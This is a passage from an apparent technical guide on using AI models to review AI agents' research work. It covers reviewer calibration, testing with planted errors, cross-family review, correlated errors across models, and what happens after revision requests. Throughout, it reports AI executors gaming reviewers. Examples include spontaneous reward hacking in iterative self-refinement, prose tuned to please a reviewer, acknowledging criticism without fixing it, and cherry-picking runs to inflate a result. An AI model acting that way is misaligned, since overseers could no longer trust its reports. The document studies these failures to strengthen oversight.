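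A reviewer's confidence is calibrated only for the mix of sound and flawed work on which it was tested. Suppose a reviewer is calibrated on a test set in which half the artifacts are flawed, and it approves an artifact with a confidence of 0.9. The probability of a flaw is then 10 percent in the test set. By Elkan's formula for a change in base rate, it would be about 5 percent in a setting where 30 percent of artifacts are flawed, and 21 percent where 70 percent are. The formula assumes that the share of flawed artifacts changes between settings, but not what flawed or sound artifacts look like.

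Once a team has checked the AI reviewer's confidence against outcomes, it can use that confidence to decide which verdicts need a human. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accept a model's judgment only when its confidence is above a threshold, which they set to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. They pass the remaining cases to stronger models. On one set of chatbot answers, this method guaranteed over 80 percent agreement while judging almost 80 percent of the cases. The guarantee covers agreement with human judgment, so it doesn't help with errors that the humans also miss.

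### Testing a reviewer locally

Published detection rates vary too much between tests to give r for a particular project, so a team has to measure its own. It could start with 200 past artifacts that people have checked carefully, leave 100 unchanged as controls, and plant one serious error in each of the other 100. The errors should resemble those its executor has made, such as reporting the best of five runs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar test in which researchers altered 25 claims to inflate the results and asked an auditing agent to identify them and cite evidence from the record of the work.

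The reviewer should get the same prompt and packet as in normal use, in a fresh session, with no hint that it is a test. The packet's contents can greatly affect accuracy. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit experiment in which accuracy was 53.7 percent with the manuscript alone and 81.5 percent with files from the workflow. The team then counts refusals, not mentions of the planted error, and someone should read each refusal to check that the reason was good.

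If the reviewer refuses 60 percent of the corrupted artifacts and 10 percent of the clean ones, the 95 percent intervals depend on the size of the test as follows.

| Artifacts in each group | Interval for r | Interval for f |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39–78% | 3–30% |
| 100 | 50–69% | 6–17% |
| 400 | 55–65% | 7–13% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the usual normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that approximation with fewer than a few hundred cases. For example, if a reviewer refused none of 20 clean artifacts, the approximation would give an interval of zero width, as if the team had proved that f is zero. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16 percent. Reviewing the same 20 artifacts five times shows how often the reviewer's verdict changes, but the sample size is still 20.

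With 100 artifacts in each group and p known to be 0.3, the extremes of the intervals for r and f put the share of flawed work among approved artifacts between 12 and 21 percent. In practice, p can be calculated from R, the share of real artifacts the reviewer refuses, but not from the test set, which is half flawed by design. Since R = pr + (1 − p)f, it follows that p = (R − f)/(r − f). If the reviewer refuses 25 percent of real artifacts, p is (0.25 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1), or 0.3.

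*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent correction and gives an interval that allows for uncertainty in all three measured rates. With 400 real artifacts and the test of 100 in each group, the interval for p runs from about 16 to 43 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labeled cases of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

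*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between test cases and real ones can bias the result, and that the paper's proposed diagnostics may not detect this. A thorough human audit of a random sample of approved work is a useful cross-check. If auditors find flaws in 8 of 50 approved artifacts, the estimated share of approved work with flaws is 16 percent, with an interval from 8 to 29 percent. This estimate requires no assumptions about p, r or f, but it counts artifacts as sound when the auditors miss their flaws.

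The same test can check calibration if the reviewer states a confidence with each verdict, but it needs many verdicts at each confidence level. If 34 of 40 verdicts given at about 0.9 confidence are right, the 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 71 to 93 percent, which is too wide to confirm or rule out the stated 0.9.

A team should repeat the test whenever the reviewer, its prompt or the executor changes. In the *HALLMARK* experiments, rewording the prompt moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 7 to 15 percent between May and September 2026 on the same references. A reviewer can also catch a smaller share of errors when the executor improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a model-based checker that rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger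 model's. If r fell to 0.17 in the first example, with p and f unchanged, 28 percent of approved work would be flawed, compared with 30 percent before review.

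## Whether the reviewer should be a different model

A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the executor will approve them, however well it does on other work. Designers therefore try to make the reviewer independent, but they use "independent" in three senses. The reviewer may start in a fresh context without the executor's conversation, belong to a different model family, or have evidence and tools beyond the text under review.

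| What differs | Errors it can expose | Errors it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Steps that look justified only to someone who followed the executor's reasoning | Decisions that the conversation settled but the document omits; misconceptions that every copy of the model shares |
| Model family | Mistakes and habits that come from one developer's training | Mistakes that models from several developers share |
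| Evidence or tools | Claims that the logs, the cited papers or a rerun contradict | Poor judgment about what the evidence means |

In the translation project, the logs show that 2.1 is the best of five runs but the table doesn't, so a reviewer would need the logs to find this out, whether it was a fresh copy of the executor's model or a model from another company.

### Starting a new conversation

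*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the effect of context alone. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

| What the reviewer had | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| The artifact only, in a fresh session | 27% | 32% |
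| The artifact and the original request, in a fresh session | 22% | 27% |
| The whole conversation | 28% | 26% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 23% | 21% |

On a measure that combines the two columns, the fresh reviewer with only the artifact did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single same-session review. Song originally reported a significant advantage over the single review too, but later found that 92 percent of the finding descriptions from one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody could confirm that those findings came from a review, so Song excluded the run, and that advantage was no longer significant.

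Song cites other evidence that models treat their own work differently. In Tsui's research on 14 open models, the models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from outside. The average rate of such failures was 64.5 percent, though none of the models tested was a reasoning model. Starting a new session takes so few resources that even a small benefit would justify it.

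A fresh reviewer can miss decisions that were left out of the document. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), experimenters removed three decisions from each of 47 software designs. A fresh reviewer that also received the earlier conversation found about one more of the three missing decisions than a reviewer without it, and the two did about equally well on defects visible in the document. If the translation team had agreed to test two language pairs and the manuscript mentions only one, a reviewer without the plan can't know that anything is missing. The remedy is to give the reviewer a record of the decisions without the executor's arguments. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides on code review, gives similar advice and warns that sharing the executor's diagnosis anchors the reviewer to it.

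### The case for another family

Yang and colleagues define a model family as models that share a lineage or provider, so all Claude models form one family and all GPT models another. In *cross-family review*, the reviewer and the executor come from different families. By default, ARIS pairs a Claude executor with a GPT reviewer or the reverse, but users can choose otherwise.

The main argument for using a different model is that a model reviewing its own work has the same learned assumptions as when it did the work, so it is likely to repeat the same errors. Yang and colleagues also cite studies of debates between models, in which groups of different models produced more varied criticism than copies of one model.

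They also compare review to bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In the stochastic version, each machine pays at random from a fixed distribution, and in the adversarial version, an opponent sets the payouts. They liken self-review to the stochastic version and cross-family review to the adversarial one, which they consider harder to game. They add that two players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, more efficiently than a larger group does. Later in the report, they call this a "design analogy", not a formal result. Even a real equilibrium would not guarantee a correct paper, because the executor and reviewer could settle on a wrong draft that satisfies both.

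Yang and colleagues describe one overnight run in which ARIS completed four rounds of review and removed unsupported claims, but they say this is not causal evidence that cross-family review is superior. For future work, they propose a test on at least 12 drafts, with equal computing budgets. It would compare one model criticizing itself, two copies of one model, and two different models, with each taking a turn as the reviewer.

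The best controlled evidence comes from problems with known answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model solved each problem and another judged the solution. The researchers measured

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

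The example reviewer that reduced the share of flawed work from 30 to 16 percent would have a verifier gain of 14 points. In the experiments, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

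Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models gain little from checking themselves because they already do it while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions but only 1 to 2 percent of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Part of the gap may also arise because a strong model's own solutions contain few errors to filter out, while solutions from weaker families leave more room for improvement. That can't explain the whole gap, since verifier gain also fell as the two models' solutions became more alike.

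A smaller experiment suggests the same. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review detected the most errors, but only a reviewer from a different model family significantly improved the final answers.

### How often models make the same mistake

If models from different developers made unrelated mistakes, choosing another family would solve most of the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they calculated

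agreement when wrong = questions where both give the same wrong answer / questions where both are wrong

When two models on the Helm leaderboard both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. That average covers 71 models. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A reviewer from a different company may therefore make many of the same mistakes as the model it reviews.

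More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. On Helm, agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, sharing a developer added 7, and sharing a base architecture added 8.

Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because all models are prone to some of the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimating from the other models how often two wrong answers to each question would match.

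Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a different measure, which also corrects for accuracy. Two models that are right 90 percent of the time agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the models pick the same option if each chooses according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these would reach. If the models' average probabilities for the right option are a and b, and each question has k options, expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1). For two models at 80 percent on four-option questions, this is about 65 percent. If they agree 76 percent of the time, κ is about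 0.31. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

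Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a test with known preferences. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. Across the six frontier models in the study, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The errors of five much weaker open models had a correlation of 0.20 with one another and only 0.07 with those of the frontier models.

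Mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate this result. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly counts as making the same error. These false errors make up a larger share of a good model's errors because it makes few real ones. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10 percent of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the weaker models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

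Other tasks give similar results. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of easier tests. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

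Correlations like these don't contradict Lu and colleagues, because a second model can still catch errors. But they mean a model from another company is far from an independent reviewer. None of these tests measured whether two models overlook the same flaw in a research paper, which could happen more or less often than choosing the same wrong answer.

### Favoring familiar work

Shared errors also affect how models grade each other, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges on Helm overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

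Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, compared with 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent. Using a different model from the executor as the reviewer therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two make similar mistakes.

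Programmers already use same-product review on a large scale. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared body of code, that one AI product had written and at least one AI product had reviewed. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269, with 4,773 counted in both groups because they received both kinds of review. GitHub's Copilot reviewed 96 percent of its own AI-reviewed pull requests, compared with 0.5 percent for Claude Code.

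Three of the four reviewers with enough data commented more on their own work than on other products' work. If products were lenient toward their own work, we might expect them to comment on it less.

| Reviewer | Average comments on other products' work | Average comments on its own product's work |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

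This doesn't show that self-review is stricter. The higher averages came mainly from a minority of pull requests with many comments, and the two groups may have differed in size, programming language and project. Two products can also run on the same model, and one product can use several, so comparing products isn't the same as comparing models. Most importantly, nobody knows which changes contained defects, so the study can't show which reviewers missed more of them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest planting defects in pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model and an independent one.

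The results of such an experiment would apply fairly directly to a research project's scripts, but less certainly to its manuscripts. A programmer can often settle a disputed bug by reproducing it, as the UT Austin slides recommend, but no test can show whether a baseline was fair or a conclusion too broad. A reviewer that is good at finding bugs might also approve a result chosen as the best of five seeds, because choosing it that way doesn't break the code.

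### What a panel adds

If one reviewer shares some of the executor's errors, a project might add several more. But the new reviewers also share errors with one another. A common way to express the loss is an effective number of reviewers. If n reviewers have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

reviewers with unrelated errors. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three amount to about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2 votes, and five would have been worth almost 2. No number of additional judges with the same correlation could exceed about 2.6.

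The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Some items contained ambiguous sentences, so "wrong" may only mean that the models read them differently from most people.

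Reviewers at a gate write findings as well as vote, and the project can use all of those findings, but each new reviewer adds less when its findings overlap with earlier ones. Suppose two reviewers each detect a share r of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The second then catches a share r(1 − ρ) of the errors that the first missed. With ten errors and r = 0.6, the first finds six. The second adds 2.4 if their misses are uncorrelated, 1.2 if ρ is 0.5, and none if ρ is 1. Two models' criticisms of the *Nature* papers overlapped 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two humans' criticisms.

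With three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs don't show how many errors the whole panel will miss. For example, suppose three reviewers each miss two of four errors, and every pair has exactly one miss in common. All three could miss the same error, or each error could be caught by at least one of them.

| Error | Missed in panel 1 by | Missed in panel 2 by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
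| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | A and B |

The first panel misses one error, and the second finds all four. Chen proves more generally that if every model in a group fails on a share β of the questions, no vote or other method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2 percent, while correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 percent. This rests on only 17 problems, so the true excess is uncertain. When Chen removed the answer options from graduate-level science questions, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7 percent. A team can measure this share for its own panel by planting errors and counting those that no reviewer mentions.

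Voting can also discard a correct minority opinion. In Hossain and colleagues' panel of ten open judges, the majority was wrong on 319 RewardBench pairs, and removing one group of judges with similar errors corrected 104 of them. If one reviewer reports that the 2.1 in the table matches only the first log and four others approve the table, the disagreement should be settled by checking the logs rather than by counting votes.

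### Weaker but different reviewers

The value of a different reviewer depends on how many errors it can find. Suppose the current reviewer detects 60 percent of errors, and a similar, equally strong reviewer's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the current one's. By the formula above, the similar reviewer would catch 30 percent of the errors the current one missed. A reviewer whose misses were independent would have to detect more than 30 percent of errors to do better. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model that found under 3 percent of planted errors, would add almost nothing even if its misses were independent. A weaker reviewer may also raise more false objections, which somebody has to check.

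Hossain and colleagues tested a mixed panel of six frontier judges and five weaker open ones. On RewardBench, the mixed panel had an effective size of 3.8, compared with 1.4 for the GPT, Claude and Grok panel, but its majority was right less often (91.5 percent compared with 93.3 percent). On a second set of 300 pairs, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel's majority was right more often (71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent). Both differences in accuracy could be due to chance. But they fit the calculation, in which weak judges help more when the strong ones lose most of their lead in accuracy.

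### A model or an executable check

A project could instead put the same effort into a program that tests the claim. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model chose among candidate solutions to programming problems by predicting their outputs on a set of tests. Its choices were only slightly worse than those based on running the tests. Running the code is more reliable, but prediction is useful when the code is too slow or expensive to run.

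A short script that averages the five logs would be more useful for checking the translation table than a third or fourth model that reads only the manuscript. But the script would miss any problem that nobody wrote a check for, such as a leak of test sentences. A model from a different family may notice problems of this kind that the executor's own model tends to overlook.

The check also needs some independence from the executor. If the executor treats "gain" as the best result, it may write a check that takes the highest of the five numbers, and the table will pass. Someone else should write the check, or the executor should write it before the results exist, with the rule for combining the runs already fixed.

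## What happens after a revise decision

A revise decision improves the work only if the executor then makes a good change. If the reviewer has found a real flaw, the executor may fix it, leave it, or replace it with a different error. If the work was already sound, the executor may leave it unchanged, which wastes only time, or damage it.

In the translation project, the executor could respond in several ways when the reviewer asks for the mean gain instead of the best run's 2.1 points. If it reports the mean of 0.6, it fixes the table. If it replies that it has clarified the result but leaves the 2.1 in place, it changes nothing. If it drops the run that showed a loss and reports 0.8, the mean of the other four, it replaces one error with another. A later revision could also do damage if a reviewer complained that the corrected table sounded too uncertain and the executor responded by writing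 that cleaning definitely helps.

A gate has to count how many artifacts the executor repairs and how many it damages, because finding errors doesn't improve the work by itself. The number of sound artifacts rises with each repair and falls each time a revision damages a sound one. If the reviewer refused every flawed artifact but the executor repaired none of them, the work would be no better.

### One executor and three reviewers

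Faizan Tanveer counted the outcome of every refusal in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a small experiment from September 2026. The executor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tried 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. The first was the same model as the executor, the second was gpt-oss-20b, from a different family, and the third was Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model that can solve almost none of these problems. When a reviewer refused a solution, the executor received the critique and could revise once. A program then checked the final numbers against the answer key.

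| | Self-review | Cross-family reviewer | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions refused | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answer damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review found far more of the errors than the cross-family reviewer (recall of 0.85, compared with 0.56), but it also refused 35 percent of the right answers, compared with 2 percent. The cross-family reviewer's gain of 12 points is statistically significant. Self-review's gain of 6 points could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two gains. Self-review made 6.6 refusals for each repair, and the cross-family reviewer made 2.3. The weak reviewer doubled the number of tokens (units of text that models process)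 and changed no answers.

In one case of damage, the executor first gave the correct answer, 17. The self-reviewer then cited a theorem about triangles that didn't apply and objected that some of the circles the executor had counted must coincide. The executor changed its answer to 7.

The executor changed only 3 of the 18 right answers that self-review refused, making all three wrong. Tanveer attributes the low damage to "revision inertia", meaning that the executor ignored most of the bad advice. If it had changed all 18 and made the same nine repairs, accuracy would have fallen to 43 percent. But inertia can't be the whole explanation, because the executor also changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review refused. It may have solved each problem again, usually reaching the same answer if its first was right and a different one if its first was wrong. The experiment never had the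 executor try again without a critique, so some of the repairs may be due more to the second attempt than to the reviewer.

The provider's usage limit cut off 16 of the cross-family reviewer's 100 reviews, and the experiment counted these unreadable reviews as acceptances, so that reviewer's true recall may be higher than 0.56. To stay within the limit, Tanveer showed all the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which could hide an error in an early step.

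Tanveer calls the experiment a pilot. It tested one executor, with one round of revision, on problems of similar difficulty with numeric answers. It had only one capable reviewer from another model family, so it can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did better because of its family or its mathematical ability. Revisions of research papers are also harder to classify than numeric answers, since an executor can repair one paragraph and damage another in the same revision.

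### Relying on approvals or on refusals

Tanveer's counts also show how far to trust each reviewer's decisions.

| | Self-review | Cross-family reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 41 | 72 |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 7 (17%) | 21 (29%) |
| Answers refused | 59 | 28 |
| Refused answers that were wrong | 41 (69%) | 27 (96%) |

Self-review would be better for a project that publishes whatever the reviewer accepts, since fewer of the answers accepted by self-review were wrong. The cross-family reviewer was almost always right to refuse, so it would be better for a project that stops work or spends money whenever the reviewer refuses.

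The choice also depends on who makes the repairs. If an expert could correct every refused answer, accuracy would reach 93 percent after self-review and 79 percent after cross-family review, but the expert would have to check 59 answers after self-review instead of 28. When the executor made the repairs, accuracy was 58 percent after self-review and 64 percent after cross-family review. High recall helps more when whoever makes the repairs is good at it and can recognize a false alarm.

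The 29 percent figure is uncertain because the 72 accepted answers include the 16 with unreadable reviews. Without them, the share of wrong answers would fall below self-review's 17 percent only if at least 12 of the 16 were wrong. That is possible, because harder problems may lead to longer reviews, which are more likely to hit a usage limit. With samples this small, chance could also explain the gap between 17 and 29 percent, but it is much less likely to explain the gap between 69 and 96 percent.

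The revised answers were the least reliable. After the executor revised its work, 35 of the 59 answers refused by self-review were wrong, as were 15 of the 28 refused by the cross-family reviewer. In this experiment, a workflow that accepted revised work without a second review would have passed answers that were more likely to be wrong than right.

### Correct criticism that changes nothing

An executor, the agent that does the work, may receive a correct criticism and change nothing. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened on 4,181 olympiad problems. It compared two ways of organizing copies of the same model, gpt-oss-120b. In one, a pipeline, a planner divided up the problem, an executor solved it, and a reviewer sent the executor advice. In the other, an open discussion, three agents worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it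 before submission.

| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Correct criticisms that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| False alarms that left a right answer unchanged | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but its advice had much less effect. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. This tendency to disregard advice also protected the pipeline from bad advice, so a team that makes its executor follow the reviewer more closely should expect more damage from false alarms.

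The difference in uptake (how often correct criticism changes the answer) may not fully explain the difference in accuracy, because the two designs also differed in who could see the answer and who had to approve it, and the discussion used about 50 percent more tokens. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 models, correct criticism again changed answers far more often in the discussion (74 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent), but the overall ranking of the systems changed.

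When the researchers required the executor to acknowledge each criticism, the share of correct criticisms that changed the answer fell from 33.6 to 17.5 percent, and final accuracy fell from 85.2 to 82.5 percent. The executor could acknowledge a criticism without changing its answer. Putting the criticism directly into the executor's working context raised accuracy slightly, to 86.3 percent, even though only 22.7 percent of correct criticisms changed the answer.

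An executor that does respond may still get the answer wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied what happened when models changed their answers while debating with copies of themselves or reviewing their own work. In 14 combinations of model, method and test, between 53 and 94 percent of the changed answers were wrong. The highest rate came from a very small Llama model on school arithmetic, and the lowest from Gemini 2.5 Flash on graduate-level science questions. The paper counts any changed answer as a "detection", whether or not anyone had identified an error, so its figures don't directly describe revisions after a separate reviewer's critique.

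Revision raises accuracy when it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Nilayam and colleagues argue that adding agents or rounds can't improve expected accuracy while most changes lead to wrong answers, but replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. In Tanveer's experiment, half of the changes after cross-family review led to wrong answers, yet accuracy rose by 12 points because 12 wrong answers were corrected and no right ones were spoiled. The evidence on how often revision spoils right answers is confusing. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2 percent of changes started from a right answer. But when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions, its accuracy fell by 2 points even though about a third of its changes led to right answers. That is hard to explain unless the model spoiled many right answers.

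### Scores that rise with each revision

Most research outputs have no answer key, so a workflow may measure its progress by the reviewer's score. *HLER* (2026) describes a system for economic research in which a reviewer model scores each draft from 1 to 10. Over 12 completed runs, the average score rose from 4.8 for first drafts to 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 for final drafts. Clarity improved by 2.1 points, the credibility of the causal argument by 1.4 and novelty by only 0.3. Some of this may be real progress, since the reviewer often requested more checks of the results. But the same model requested the changes and scored them, and the largest gain was in clarity.

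In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues sent papers back for revision if an AI reviewer had scored them below 6. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 machine-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers. Both averages rose from just below the acceptance threshold to just above it.

People then checked whether the revisions to the machine-written papers had addressed the reviewer's criticisms. They set aside 56 issues that no change to the text could fix and found improvements on 81 of the other 174, which is 47 percent of the fixable issues and 35 percent of all 230. By the third round, the reviewer had accepted every machine-written paper, even though nobody had run the experiments and editing could not supply the missing evidence.

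Part of the increase could have happened without any revision. A paper may score below 6 partly through bad luck, so its score may rise on a second review even if nothing has changed. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, measured this noise on 984 papers submitted to language technology conferences. When a model reviewed the unedited papers repeatedly, 27 percent ended with a higher score than they started with and 28 percent with a lower one. After ten rounds of cosmetic edits in response to reviews, 36 percent scored higher and 22 percent lower. The edits raised scores slightly, but reporting only that 36 percent of papers improved would count a lot of noise as progress.

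An author or an executor can also write text to please or mislead a reviewer. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that stylistic rewriting by a model raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points.

Yang and colleagues, who developed ARIS, documented an overnight run in which the reviewer's score for a single paper rose from 5.0 to 7.5 over four rounds. The run took about eight hours and included more than 20 experiments. Removing unsupported claims improved the paper regardless of the score, but one run can't show how much of the 2.5-point increase came from better evidence, better prose or chance, and the developers decline to generalize from it. They warn that a review loop can fit a paper to the reviewer's preferences, and that too many rounds can make the paper worse.

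A reviewer's scores can rise while the quality of the work falls. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised college application essays over five rounds, and another copy of GPT-3.5 judged them. The judge could see earlier versions of the essay and its own feedback on them. Its scores stayed well above the original essay's score even as human ratings fell toward the end. A copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. When the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was no longer significant. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 and may be weaker still in current models, but the experiment is a good reason not to let a reviewer that has followed every draft make the final decision alone.

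### Four chances to pass

A loop that ends at the first approval gives a flaw several chances to get through. ARIS, for example, reviews a draft up to four times, or fewer if the draft meets the stopping conditions sooner. Suppose the executor never repairs a particular flaw, and the reviewer in each round has an independent 40 percent chance of passing the work. The chance that all four reviews reject it is 0.6⁴, or 13 percent, so the flaw gets through 87 percent of the time.

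Sound work gets the same extra chances, so almost everything passes in the end. In the earlier example, 30 percent of artifacts are flawed and the reviewer refuses 10 percent of sound ones. After a single review, 16 percent of approved work is flawed. After up to four rounds without repairs, that share rises to 27 percent, close to the 30 percent expected with no review.

After cross-family review, Tanveer's executor repaired 12 of the 27 wrong answers that the reviewer refused, or 44 percent. If an executor did as well after every refusal, repairs would lower the share of flawed artifacts that pass with their flaw within four rounds to 59 percent.

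Both calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If every reviewer missed exactly the same flaws, a flaw caught in the first round would be caught in every round, and only 40 percent of flaws would ever pass. Differences between reviewers help to catch flaws when every reviewer has to approve, but give flaws more chances to pass when one approval is enough.

### Closing each finding

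A project can prevent much of this by settling the list of required changes when the reviewer returns its decision. The executor then has to deal with every item, and the reviewer starts the next review from that list instead of forming a new overall impression. An open item stays open regardless of any later score. In the translation project, the list would contain the two changes from the decision record.

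| Required change | Evidence the executor returns | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Report the mean gain with its interval | The new table, and the output of a script that averages all five logs | Fixed code compares the two |
| Remove the statement that cleaning raises the score | The old and new wording, everywhere the statement appeared | The reviewer reads the table, abstract and conclusion |

Asking for evidence that each finding has been resolved is different from asking for an acknowledgement, which made matters worse in the experiment by Yang, Jiang and colleagues. An executor can write "We have corrected the gain" without changing the table. The script's output would show if the gain was still 2.1, or if it was 0.8 because the unfavorable run had been left out. If the executor thinks a finding is mistaken, it should be able to return evidence against it instead of making the change. Otherwise,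 a strict list would force it to damage sound work whenever the reviewer raised a false alarm.

The project can also check the reviewer's findings before the executor acts on them. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a system for writing olympiad proofs with this as an optional step. A verifier lists the errors and gaps in a proof, and a second check removes any that aren't real problems before the model revises the proof. Such a check might have prevented some of the 18 false refusals in Tanveer's self-review condition, though the same model could also approve its own bad criticism.

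A cap on rounds gives a flaw fewer chances to pass and limits false findings. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, reused the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from the cross-context experiment to test whether a second review would help. After the first review, the reviewer asked questions, a separate copy of the model answered them in the role of the author, and a new session reviewed the artifact again. The second round added about one real error for every nine false findings and found no new errors in half of the artifacts.

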